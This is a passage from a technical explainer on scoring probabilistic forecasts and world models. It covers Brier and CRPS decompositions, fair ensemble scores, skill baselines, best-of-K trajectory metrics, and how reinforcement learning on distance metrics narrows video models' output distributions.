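|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 | infinite |
| 10% and 90% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 2.08 |

The last row shows the forecaster who mixes up left and right. Their resolution is as high as the best forecaster's, because their forecasts still separate the two kinds of fork. Anyone who noticed the mistake could swap the two numbers and get a score of 0.09. Relabelling the forecasts after seeing enough outcomes can often repair a reliability error, but it cannot help the 50% forecaster, who gives the same forecast at every fork.

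Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used the decomposition to compare UK temperature forecasts from MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's physics-based ensemble, and the ensemble version of AIFS, a learned model. MOGREPS-UK had better resolution, especially for the next day or two, and resolution generally fell for both at longer lead times. At five days, AIFS overtook MOGREPS-UK at intermediate temperature thresholds. The Brier score alone would not have shown whether such a lead came from better information or only from better-calibrated probabilities.

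### Scoring a handful of rollouts

So far the forecast has been a probability, but a world model supplies only samples. The natural thing to do is to use the share $\hat q$ of the $K$ rollouts that go left as the forecast. This adds a penalty. The share varies by chance with variance $q(1-q)/K$, independently of the real ball, so the expected Brier score becomes

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{K}.$$

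The extra term is zero for a model that always produces the same outcome, and largest for a model that sends half its balls each way. At the fork, a model with the correct probabilities has an expected score of $0.21(1 + 1/K)$, while "always left" scores 0.30 for any $K$.

| Rollouts per fork | Correct model (0.7) | "Always left" | Left probability with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
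| 1 | 0.420 | 0.300 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 0.300 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.300 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.214 | 0.300 | 0.70 |

With one or two rollouts, the correct model scores worse than the collapsed "always left" model. With three or more, it scores better than the collapsed model, but a moderately overconfident model still beats both. Adding forks would not change this, because the scores in the table are already averages over infinitely many forks.

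Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, shows how to remove the bias. The penalty is $q(1-q)/K$, and although a tester doesn't know $q$, the rollouts provide an estimate. The average value of $\hat q(1-\hat q)$ is $q(1-q)(K-1)/K$, so dividing $\hat q(1-\hat q)$ by $K-1$ gives a quantity whose average is exactly the penalty. Subtracting it gives the fair Brier score:

$$(\hat q - y)^2 - \frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{K-1}.$$

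Its expected value is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$ for any $K$ above 1, the same as if the tester knew the model's probabilities. For the fork with three rollouts, the correct model's expected score falls from 0.28 to 0.21, while "always left" stays at 0.30.

The fair score is the same for an ensemble with one wrong member as for an ensemble with none. For example, if two of three rollouts go left and the ball goes left, the fair score is $\frac{1}{9} - \frac{1}{9} = 0$, the same as if all three had gone left. Ferro explains that this is necessary because a model with the correct probabilities will occasionally produce a rare event in a single rollout, and any penalty for that would favor a model that never produces the event.

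The correction divides by $K - 1$, so it breaks down for a single rollout, and no other formula can replace it. With one rollout, "left" and "right" each have an expected score, and unless the two scores are equal, a model does best by always producing the outcome with the better score. The only fair scores for a single rollout are therefore trivial ones that can't distinguish between sensible models. Averaging over many scenes doesn't solve this problem, although it does make up for having only one recorded future per scene.

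The correction's practical effect depends on the ensemble. Ferro compared two seasonal rainfall forecasts, from ECMWF and Météo-France, and found that the correction lowered their scores by about 5% and usually left their order unchanged. With the 32 or 50 rollouts that CaliBench and PAWBench use, it would change a correct model's Brier score by 2 to 3%. That is small compared with the difference between a good model and a collapsed one, but it could matter when comparing two good models.

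### The continuous ranked probability score

Many quantities of interest are numbers, such as a car's speed or tomorrow's temperature. One could choose a threshold, say 25 km/h, and compute the Brier score for the event that the speed is at or below it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this for every possible threshold and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

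Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value at or below $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ was at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. The score at each threshold is proper, so the total is proper too, and it is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, it is the most popular scoring rule for numerical quantities in meteorology.

An equivalent formula is easier to use with rollouts:

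$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. In words, it is the mean distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the mean distance between the samples.

Suppose four rollouts of a traffic simulator give a car's speed at a junction as 10, 14, 18 and 22 km/h, and the recorded speed is 18. The distances to the outcome are 8, 4, 0 and 4, so their mean is 4. The mean distance between rollouts, taken over all 16 ordered pairs including each rollout paired with itself, is 5. CRPS is the first mean minus half the second, or $4 - 2.5 = 1.5$ km/h. For a single-number forecast, the second term is zero and CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so a forecast of 16 km/h would score 2. Probabilistic and single-valued models can therefore be compared on the same scale.

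The second term keeps CRPS from penalizing spread. Suppose the left and right exits of the fork are a metre apart and the forecast is for the ball's final position. For a model with the correct probabilities, a rollout and the real ball end up at different exits 42% of the time, so the mean distance between them is 0.42 m. For the collapsed model, which always predicts left, the mean distance is 0.30 m, so it would score better on distance alone. But two rollouts from the correct model also differ 42% of the time, and the second term subtracts half their mean distance, which lowers the correct model's score to 0.21 m. The collapsed model's rollouts are all the same, so its score stays at 0.30 m. These values match the Brier scores because there are only two possible positions and they are one unit apart.

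Only a factor of one half makes 0.7 the best forecast at the fork. Without the second term, the best forecast would be 1. If we subtracted the full mean distance between samples, it would be 0.6, so the score would reward too much spread. Gneiting and Raftery give a related example, the mean squared distance from the samples to the outcome with nothing subtracted. That score is improper, and the best strategy under it is to forecast the mean with no uncertainty.

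CRPS also accounts for near misses. If the recorded speed is 18 km/h, a forecast concentrated at 20 km/h gets a much better score than one concentrated at 60. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability density at 18, so it can rate both forecasts equally bad. The energy score extends CRPS to several quantities at once, such as a car's positions over eight seconds, by replacing the distance between numbers with the distance between vectors.

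Small ensembles bias CRPS in the same direction as the Brier score. In the four-rollout example, the 16 pairs included four of a rollout with itself, whose distance is always zero. This makes the spread look smaller than it is. The fair CRPS leaves these pairs out:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}|x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2K(K-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|.$$

For the car, the mean distance between different rollouts is 6.67 km/h and the fair score is 0.67 km/h. To show the size of the bias, Ferro took outcomes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and calculated which forecast spread gets the best uncorrected score. That spread was 0.38 with two ensemble members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight.

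The logarithmic score can err the other way, favouring ensembles with too much spread. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) reports this for normal distributions when no correction is applied. Two testers using small ensembles and different accepted scores could therefore lead a developer to adjust spread in opposite directions.

*Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses fair versions of CRPS and the Brier score to compare ensembles of different sizes consistently. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues deliberately made no such adjustment when they compared 18 MOGREPS-UK members with 50 AIFS members. For a calibrated ensemble of $K$ independent members, the uncorrected CRPS is too high by a factor of $1 + 1/K$, or about 6% for 18 members and 2% for 50. This would have put MOGREPS-UK at a disadvantage, but it still had the better CRPS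 at every lead time except day five.

The correction assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution. Different random seeds normally ensure this for a video generator. The assumption fails for systems that deliberately pick a varied set of trajectories and for some neural networks that adjust a whole weather ensemble together. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) examines the second case. The learned weather model GenCast has a limited set of initial conditions and must reuse them in a larger ensemble, which *GenCast* (2023) gives as a reason for using the uncorrected score. Ferro shows that a fair score can exist for dependent members if one knows the correlation between them, but estimating that correlation from the same ensemble makes the score unfair.

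Another argument for the uncorrected score is that people usually make decisions from the samples they have, not from the unknown distribution behind them, as the documentation of the scoringrules software library notes (*Ensemble forecasts*). If a robot will plan with four rollouts, the uncorrected score for four rollouts evaluates the forecast that the robot receives. The fair score is better for finding out whether the model has learned the right probabilities.

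### Skill scores and simple baselines

A Brier score of 0.09 means little by itself. At forks where 95% of balls go left, a forecaster who always says 95% scores 0.0475 without looking at anything. Scores are directly comparable only on the same cases, and even then it helps to know what a simple method would achieve. A skill score expresses the improvement over such a baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{average score of the model}}{\text{average score of the baseline}}.$$

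A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. Meteorologists often use climatology as the baseline, meaning the event's long-run frequency for that place and season. Another common baseline is persistence, the forecast that nothing will change.

At the tilted forks, the long-run frequency is 50%, so the 90/10 forecaster has a skill of $1 - 0.09/0.25 = 0.64$ and the 100/0 forecaster has 0.60. If the baseline were a rule that forecasts 90% or 10% depending on the tilt, the first forecaster's skill would be zero and the second's would be negative. Someone can therefore report a high skill by choosing a weak baseline. Gneiting and Raftery also point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, Murphy showed that the possible gain from exploiting this becomes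 negligible as the number of independent cases grows.

*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a result. Maheshwari tested video models that predict a compressed representation of future video instead of its pixels. In these models, an encoder turns video into the representation, and a predictor forecasts how the representation will change. In each of 27,000 trials, a model saw a few seconds of first-person video of household tasks and had to pick the true continuation from eleven clips. All eleven came from the same video, so recognising the setting did not help. Guessing would be right 9.1% of the time.

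Maheshwari then repeated each test with the predictor switched off. This control selected the clip most similar to the input the model had just received.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the predictor off |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 73.6% | 44.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, larger version | 43.7% | 39.6% |
| V-JEPA 2, smaller version | 42.4% | 39.6% |
| DINO-WM | 13.6% | 31.5% |

Both versions of V-JEPA 2 are more than four times as accurate as guessing, but this is weak evidence of prediction because nearly all of that accuracy remains when the predictor is off. Expressed as a skill score, V-JEPA 2.1 makes about half as many errors as its control, whereas the V-JEPA 2 models make only 5 to 7% fewer. Both V-JEPA 2 models share a control built on the smaller encoder, so part of the larger model's advantage may come from its encoder. On one-second clips, where the near future looks most like the recent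 past, both V-JEPA 2 models did worse than the control.

DINO-WM's result is weaker evidence because its predictor takes a simulated robot's actions as input. Household video includes no such actions, so Maheshwari had to supply zeros. The result still shows that a score above chance doesn't imply a working predictor.

Retrieval accuracy is not a proper score of a predictive distribution. These models output one predicted representation and no probabilities, and the test only counts whether the best match is the true clip. At the fork, a model that always predicts left would pick the correct clip 70% of the time, and a model that knew the exact odds could not do better. For the same reason, nobody knows whether 100% is attainable in the household videos. Maheshwari suggests testing people on the same trials to find out how many of the remaining errors come from real ambiguity. The persistence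 baseline can still be used with proper scores, by reporting CRPS for both the model and a copy of the present.

### When proper scores disagree

All strictly proper scores rank the true distribution best, but they can rank two wrong distributions differently. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this remains so with infinite data. On the tilted forks, the Brier score ranks the overconfident 100/0 forecaster above the 50% forecaster, at 0.10 against 0.25, while the logarithmic score ranks the 50% forecaster higher, at 0.69 against infinity. The 50% forecaster would still have the better logarithmic score if the overconfident one said 99.95% and 0.05%, which would score 0.76.

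The disagreement makes sense if we imagine people who each take some precaution when the forecast probability of left exceeds a personal threshold. A low threshold suits someone whose precaution is a small burden compared with the harm it prevents. The 100/0 forecaster leads to lower average losses for thresholds between 10% and 90%, and the 50% forecaster does for thresholds outside that range. For example, a person who would act on a 5% chance takes no precaution when the forecast is 0%, but the ball then goes left one time in ten.

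Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by Mark Schervish that generalizes this. Subject to technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of such losses over all thresholds. The Brier score weights the thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score puts much more weight on those near 0 and 1. A tester who cares about rare but serious events therefore has a reason to prefer a score closer to the logarithmic one.

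The choice of scoring rule also affects training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained on CRPS tend to produce narrower distributions than models trained by maximum likelihood. Both methods would find the true distribution if the model could represent it exactly and had enough data. Real models can't represent it exactly, so the two methods produce different approximations. A good score doesn't guarantee calibration, because better resolution can outweigh worse reliability, as it does for the 100/0 forecaster.

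With limited data, even the true distribution may not get the best score. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated outcomes from a known skewed distribution and compared the true forecast with four forecasts that used estimated parameters. With 1,000 cases and 50-member ensembles, the true forecast ranked third by CRPS, behind two of the estimated ones, but first by the logarithmic score. With a million cases, the scores gave the same ranking. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several scores and giving confidence intervals for each.

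Those intervals also need to account for related cases. Maheshwari's 27,000 trials came from only 704 videos, and trials from one video share a room, a person and a task. Maheshwari therefore resampled whole videos instead of single trials, which made the widest interval about twice as wide. V-JEPA 2.1's advantage over its control was still between 28 and 30 percentage points.

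## Distance to the recorded future

A more common way to evaluate a world model is to measure the distance between its output and the recorded future. For video, the usual starting point is the mean squared error (MSE) between pixels, which researchers often convert to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible pixel value. Higher values are better, and halving the MSE adds 3 decibels (dB). Two other metrics are designed to match human perception more closely. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two frames, and LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from them. For cars and pedestrians, researchers measure the distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions.

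The common criticism that these metrics reward overconfidence is correct when a model submits one rollout. When it submits many and only the closest one counts, the metrics can instead reward too much spread.

### A single rollout

With $K=1$ in the earlier formula $\sigma^2(1+1/K)$, a single rollout from a perfect model has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true outcome. A model that always outputs the mean has half that error, so its PSNR is higher by $10\log_{10}2$, or about 3 dB. The gap is smaller if both models also make other errors, such as getting textures slightly wrong.

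Checking only whether the rollout has the right outcome gives the same numbers as the linear score. At the fork, the correct model matches the real ball 58% of the time, and "always left" matches it 70% of the time.

No choice of distance fixes this, because under any score for a single rollout, a model does best by always generating the video with the best expected score, however many scenes the test includes.

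### Blurred averages and likeliest outcomes

The distance determines what that one video looks like. Suppose the ball is white, the background is black, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The ball covers $A$ pixels at whichever of the two exits it takes.

Under squared error, the best value for each pixel is its mean, so the best frame shows one ball at 70% brightness on the left and another at 30% on the right, which no real ball looks like. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that a single prediction minimises squared error when it equals the mean of the possible outcomes given the input.

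Under absolute error, the best prediction for each pixel is its median. If a ball goes left more often than right, the median frame shows it fully bright on the left and absent on the right, so the model produces a sharp video of the ball going left every time. This failure is harder to notice than a blur because each video looks realistic.

| Output | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
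|---|---|---|
| Random rollout with the correct probabilities | 0.84$A$ | 0.84$A$ |
| Always left | 0.60$A$ | 0.60$A$ |
| Two ghostly balls | 0.42$A$ | 0.84$A$ |

The pixel-by-pixel median may not be a likely outcome either. If the ramp had ten equally likely exits, each exit would be empty 90% of the time, so the frame with the lowest expected absolute error would contain no ball.

How we average PSNR also matters, because it can change which kind of collapse the score favours. The 3 dB penalty applies if we average the squared errors before taking the logarithm, or if the uncertainty is spread over many small details, such as moving leaves, so that every frame has about the same error. If we compute PSNR for each frame and then average the decibels, a few near-perfect matches can raise the average a lot. Suppose every frame at the fork also has an unrelated squared error of 0.02$A$. "Always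 left" then averages 2.4 dB above the correct model, while the two ghostly balls average 3.7 dB below it.

SSIM and LPIPS penalise blur more heavily, so the ghostly balls score worse. But they still compare one rollout with one recording, so a model can get its best score by always generating the same video for a given scene.

### The best of K rollouts

People who predict trajectories usually let a model submit $K$ futures and count only the closest. Write $x^k_t$ for the position in the $k$-th rollout at time step $t$, and $y_t$ for the recorded position. The two standard metrics are

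$$\mathrm{minADE}_K = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x^k_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K = \min_k \lVert x^k_T - y_T\rVert.$$

Minimum average displacement error uses the whole path, and minimum final displacement error uses only the endpoint. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) lists 3, 5, 10 and 20 as typical values of $K$.

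At the fork, let the $K$ rollouts be independent, and count a miss if none of them goes the same way as the real ball. (If the exits are a metre apart, the miss rate is also the expected minFDE in metres.) With true probability $p$ of left and model probability $q$, the miss rate is

$$p(1-q)^K + (1-p)q^K.$$

To find the best $q$, set the derivative to zero. This gives $p(1-q)^{K-1} = (1-p)q^{K-1}$, or

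$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(K-1)}.$$

The best odds are the true odds raised to the power $1/(K-1)$. For $K=1$ the miss rate is linear in $q$, so this solution doesn't exist and the best choice is to go left every time.

| $K$ | Best left probability | Miss rate at the best probability | Correct model (0.7) | Half and half | Always left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30% | 42% | 50% | 30% |
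| 2 | 0.70 | 21% | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 11.0% | 12.2% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 6 | 0.54 | 1.4% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.51 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | under 0.001% | 30% |

The metric rewards overconfidence with one rollout and too much spread with three or more. At $K=6$, a model that ignores the true odds and sends half its balls each way misses the recorded outcome less than half as often as the correct model. This happens because once a few rollouts have gone left, another one adds almost nothing, while an extra rollout that goes right covers the rarer outcome.

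With two rollouts and only two possible outcomes, the correct probability gives the lowest expected miss rate, and the formula for the miss rate is exactly the expected Brier score. With more outcomes, the miss rate is lowest when $p_i(1-q_i)^{K-1}$ is the same for every outcome $i$ that the model generates. For three outcomes with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best model gives them 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03 for $K=2$, which is overconfident, but 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 for $K=6$, which is too even. Whether $K$ is large therefore depends on how many futures are possible.

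This may explain why the literature contains opposite complaints. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MGF*, say that the best-of-$K$ protocol pushes outputs towards the likeliest future and gives no sense of diversity. Finet and colleagues say that it rewards models that generate large and diverse sets. Either can be right, depending on $K$ and the number of possible futures. But "no sense of diversity" is too strong, since a model that always predicts left misses 30% of the time however many rollouts it submits. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the average distance between a model's trajectories, but like other diversity metrics, this doesn't test whether the predicted probabilities are right.

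The calculations so far assume independent rollouts, but a system can choose its $K$ answers together. At the fork it can submit one rollout in which the ball goes left and one in which it goes right. Its minFDE is then zero every time, whether the true probability is 0.7 or 0.99, so the score contains no information about the probabilities.

Some models learn to do this through winner-takes-all training, in which a network makes several predictions and only the one closest to the recorded outcome is updated. Letzelter and colleagues explain that under squared error, each prediction ends up at the mean of the outcomes that are closer to it than to any other prediction. With two predictions, one settles at each exit. Treating them as equally likely gives a 50/50 forecast. To recover the 0.7 and 0.3, the network needs extra outputs that learn how often each prediction is the closest.

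### The square-root result

Several groups had been training generators on the best-of-$K$ distance to make them more diverse. *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) showed that when $K$ is large and the outcome is continuous, the best model for this loss reproduces approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled to be a probability distribution.

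The proof divides a line into small bins. If the model has density $q$ in a bin, about $Kq$ of the rollouts fall near a recorded outcome there (up to the width of the bin), and the closest is at a distance proportional to $1/(Kq)$. The expected loss is then proportional to

$$\int \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy,$$

and minimising this with $\int q = 1$ gives $q \propto \sqrt{p}$. If one bin is nine times as likely as another, the best model makes it only three times as likely. For a normal distribution, taking the square root multiplies the standard deviation by 1.41.

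A simulation matched the proof. Thiede and Brahma took outcomes from a standard normal distribution and tried samplers whose density was proportional to the normal density raised to a power. With 256 samples, the best power was 0.5. They also trained a small network on a two-peaked distribution with 128 samples. Squaring the learned density brought it closer to the true distribution, reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between distributions) from 0.128 to 0.019.

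#### More than one dimension

A car's endpoint has two coordinates and its path has many more. The proof covers only one dimension, although Thiede and Brahma note that the result holds in any dimension if the distance to the nearest sample shrinks as $1/K$. In $d$ dimensions it normally shrinks more slowly. Halving the distance between neighbouring points on a line takes twice as many points, but in a plane it takes four times as many, and in $d$ dimensions $2^d$ times as many. *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) accordingly gives the typical nearest distance as being of order $(Kq)^{-1/d}$. Repeating the minimisation with this distance gives

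$$q \propto p^{\,d/(d+1)}.$$

The exponent is 1/2 on a line, 2/3 in a plane and 10/11 in ten dimensions. The square root therefore applies only on a line, and in high dimensions the best model for very large $K$ is close to the true distribution.

Mathematicians have known a closely related result, Zador's theorem, for decades. It belongs to the theory of quantisation, which studies how to represent a distribution by a limited number of points. When the loss is the distance to the power $s$, the density of the best points becomes proportional to $p^{d/(d+s)}$ as their number grows. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky (2026), in *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions*, point out that in high dimensions this limit appears only with an astronomically large number of points.

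With fewer points, the best sampler can be much narrower than the true distribution. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky studied independent random points and distributions that look the same in every direction. For moderate numbers of points, a very good strategy is to draw them uniformly from a sphere around the centre. They give an exact formula for the sphere's best radius under squared distance. In ten dimensions, this radius is about 40% of the true outcomes' average distance from the centre with 6 points, and 77% with 256. With one point the best radius is zero, so the sampler produces the blurred average again.

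One of Thiede and Brahma's results doesn't fit this theory. They repeated their normal-distribution simulation in ten dimensions and reported a best power close to 0.5 even for small $K$, which would mean a sampler wider than the truth. But the limit for large $K$ is 0.91, and smaller samples should favour an even narrower sampler. It is hard to see how the reported result could be right at very small $K$, since a single sample does best at the centre.

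Their test on real traffic is also ambiguous. They trained a network with 100 samples on trajectories from the I-80 highway, estimated the distribution of positions at each time step, and looked for the power that best sharpened it. The best power over all three time steps was 2.00, as the square-root result predicts, although the positions were two-dimensional. Perhaps the uncertainty on a highway is mostly about speed and so nearly one-dimensional. But their method of estimating the distribution also smooths it, and sharpening would partly undo that smoothing. On pedestrian data with another model, the best powers were 2.50 and 1.63 for the first two time steps and below 1 for the third, where sharpening made the estimate worse.

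For the six or twenty futures in a typical benchmark, neither the square root nor the $d/(d+1)$ rule should be used as a correction. The direction of the bias depends on the dimension and on $K$.

### One forecast, several best answers

In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) propose separating the forecast from the outputs that a metric requires. They observe that the leading models on different traffic benchmarks are tuned to different metrics, and that these metrics conflict.

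In the Waymo motion prediction benchmark, a model is given 1.1 seconds of motion and predicts six trajectories for each target road user over the next eight seconds, each with a confidence. The benchmark's metrics include minFDE, but the main one is soft mAP (mean average precision), which comes from object detection. It puts a window around the recorded endpoint, sized according to the road user's speed. Soft mAP counts the most confident trajectory that ends inside the window as a hit, ignores any others that end inside, and counts those that end outside as false alarms. The benchmark then ranks predictions from the whole dataset by confidence, separately for each type of motion, such as going straight or turning left. The score is higher when hits are near the top of these rankings.

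Suppose a car will probably go straight but might turn. A second trajectory that ends a metre beyond the first in the straight lane may reduce minFDE, but it won't improve soft mAP if both end in the same window. A second trajectory that covers the turn would be better for soft mAP.

Knoche and colleagues therefore train a model called DONUT-NLL on the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, and choose six answers only after training. Their two procedures for choosing the answers, called TraDiE (Trajectory Distribution Evaluation) policies, start by drawing 3,000 endpoints from the model's distribution and treating each as a possible true endpoint.

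For minFDE, the policy places six points at random and moves them by gradient descent to reduce the average distance from each of the 3,000 endpoints to its nearest point. It does this from ten random starts and keeps the best result.

For soft mAP, the policy puts a window around each of the 3,000 endpoints and picks the endpoint that lies in the most windows. It then removes those windows and repeats until it has six endpoints. Each endpoint's confidence is the share of the 3,000 windows that were removed when it was picked. At the fork, the policy would give one answer at the left exit with confidence 0.7 and one at the right exit with confidence 0.3.

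An earlier paper, *Motion Forecasting via Model-Based Risk Minimization* (Distelzweig, Kosman and colleagues, 2024), used a similar optimisation for minADE. It pooled the trajectories of three different models on nuScenes, another driving dataset, and chose the set with the lowest expected minADE under the pooled forecast. Submitting the most probable trajectories instead worked worse as the pool grew. In the paper's example, the five most probable trajectories covered the range of possibilities poorly.

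Among models that used neither extra training data nor lidar, the same DONUT-NLL network produced the best result on the Waymo test set on either metric, depending on the policy.

| Model | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT-NLL, answers chosen for soft mAP | 0.502 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
| DONUT-NLL, answers chosen for minFDE | 0.165 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |
| IMPACT ensemble, previous best on soft mAP | 0.480 | 10.9% | 1.13 m |
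| IMPACT end-to-end, previous best on minFDE | 0.443 | 12.7% | 1.05 m |

The first two rows come from the same predictive distribution, but one has three times the soft mAP of the other. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore be due more to how someone picked the six answers than to the model's predictive distribution.

The policies also changed which training method looked best. When predictions were scored directly, a winner-takes-all version of the model had a minFDE of 1.05 m on the validation set, and a version trained on the logarithmic score had 1.22 m. With the minFDE policy, the winner-takes-all version got slightly worse, at 1.08 m, while the other version improved to 1.02 m.

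Knoche and colleagues take such a deterioration as a sign of a bad predictive distribution, because the policy finds the best answers only if the distribution is right. They saw a larger deterioration in QCNet, an older model. QCNet represents uncertainty along the car's last heading, so it fits curved paths poorly and compensates by spreading probability too widely. The policy then also spreads the six answers too widely.

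A good theoretical reason to use minFDE this way is that, combined with its policy, it is a proper score. If the true distribution is $p$, the policy gives a model that forecasts $p$ the answers with the lowest expected minFDE, so no other forecast can do better. The score isn't strictly proper, though. At the fork, any forecast that gives some probability to both exits leads to the same two answers and a perfect score. The argument is weaker for soft mAP, because its policy is only a heuristic. Soft mAP also depends only on the order of the confidences within each type of motion, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

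The policies choose endpoints separately at three, five and eight seconds and then join them, so the resulting path may not be one a car could drive. Knoche and colleagues intend the policies for evaluation, not for planning. They report results only on Waymo, and early experiments suggested that their best training method tends to overfit on a second benchmark, Argoverse 2.

#### Does minFDE favour clusters or spread?

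Knoche and colleagues say that minFDE encourages models to cluster their answers in the main mode, while the square-root result implies that best-of-$K$ spreads probability too evenly. These claims use different baselines. Suppose two equally large regions of a plane contain 90% and 10% of the probability. With very many points, the 2/3 exponent puts about 81% of them in the likelier region. That is less than 90%, so the points are too spread out as a forecast. But it is far more than half, so they look clustered compared with a set chosen to cover as many windows as possible.

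Six answers are also few compared with the number of places where a car might end up. Knoche and colleagues show a junction where a car was much less likely to turn left than to go straight or turn right, and a winner-takes-all model predicted no left turns. The earlier calculation, with three outcomes and two rollouts, also nearly dropped the least likely outcome.

### Training on the distance

A metric has more influence when developers train on it directly. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that maximum likelihood doesn't match what people want from a world model, such as accurate and good-looking predictions. It proposes training on likelihood first, then using reinforcement learning to improve the model's scores on the metrics themselves.

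The main video experiment used RT-1, a collection of 87,212 recordings of a robot handling objects on a table. Given past frames and the robot's actions, the model generated a group of videos. The training method, GRPO, scored each video by its distance from the recorded frames, measured as the sum of absolute pixel error and LPIPS. It then made videos closer than the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

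The method rewards each rollout separately for being close to the recording. This is the single-rollout case, so in a scene with several possible futures, a model that always generates the same video earns the highest expected reward. The method also penalizes moving away from the original model, which limits this collapse. At the fork, suppose a rollout earns 1 for matching the real ball and 0 otherwise, and the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the best model multiplies the original odds of left by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, a correct probability of 0.7 for left would rise to about 0.95.

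The metrics did improve after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. When the model predicted several frames ahead, the results were:

| Model | MSE (×100) | PSNR | SSIM (×100) | LPIPS (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.659 | 23.1 dB | 80.9 | 14.8 |
| Original, resampled to avoid repeated frames | 0.593 | 23.3 dB | 81.0 | 14.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.486 | 24.1 dB | 82.4 | 13.4 |

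Part of the gain comes from fixing a fault in the original model, which often got stuck repeating a frame. Reinforcement learning reduced the repetition rate from 48.6% to 9.9%. The middle row shows that this fix doesn't explain the whole gain. The rest could come from better predictions, a narrower distribution, or both. A gain of 1 dB isn't enough to tell which, because predicting the mean instead of a random rollout can add up to 3 dB without any better knowledge of the scene.

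The paper's main text doesn't measure diversity or calibration directly, but one experiment gives suggestive evidence that training reduced diversity. Wu and colleagues generated up to 100 videos per scene and reported the best metric value among them. One video from the trained model beat the best of five from the original, but by 100 videos the original model had overtaken it. One would expect this if training had made some futures rarer. The same reversal occurs at the fork, where the model with a left probability of 0.95 misses 32% of the time with one rollout, against 42% for the correct model, but 27% against 21% with two. Wu and colleagues see their result as a limitation of current methods and note that it echoes earlier findings. A direct test would measure how much the rollouts differ from one another before and after training.

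They also trained separate versions on five metrics, including MSE, SSIM and LPIPS, and each version generally did best on the metric it was trained on. As with the traffic benchmarks, a good result partly reflects which metric the developers chose.

### Where distances are useful

The objection to single-rollout metrics depends on how uncertain the future is. A perfect model's extra squared error is $\sigma^2$, which is close to zero for the first second of the double pendulum. In such scenes the distance to the recording mostly measures accuracy, and a model that generates a different video each time is probably wrong. In the other half of *RLVR-World*, for example, language models predicted the next state of a text game whose rules usually leave little to chance. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised a small model's accuracy from 33% to 57%, and a reward designed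 for the task raised it to 63%.

Robot videos fall in between. The model receives the robot's actions as input, which removes much of the uncertainty, but an object may still slip or roll. Wu and colleagues also used their video models to estimate how often robot controllers succeed at opening and closing drawers. Human judges assessed the simulated attempts, and the estimated success rates were closer to the real ones after the video models were trained with reinforcement learning. This is evidence that the training made the models more useful for that task, even if it narrowed their distributions.

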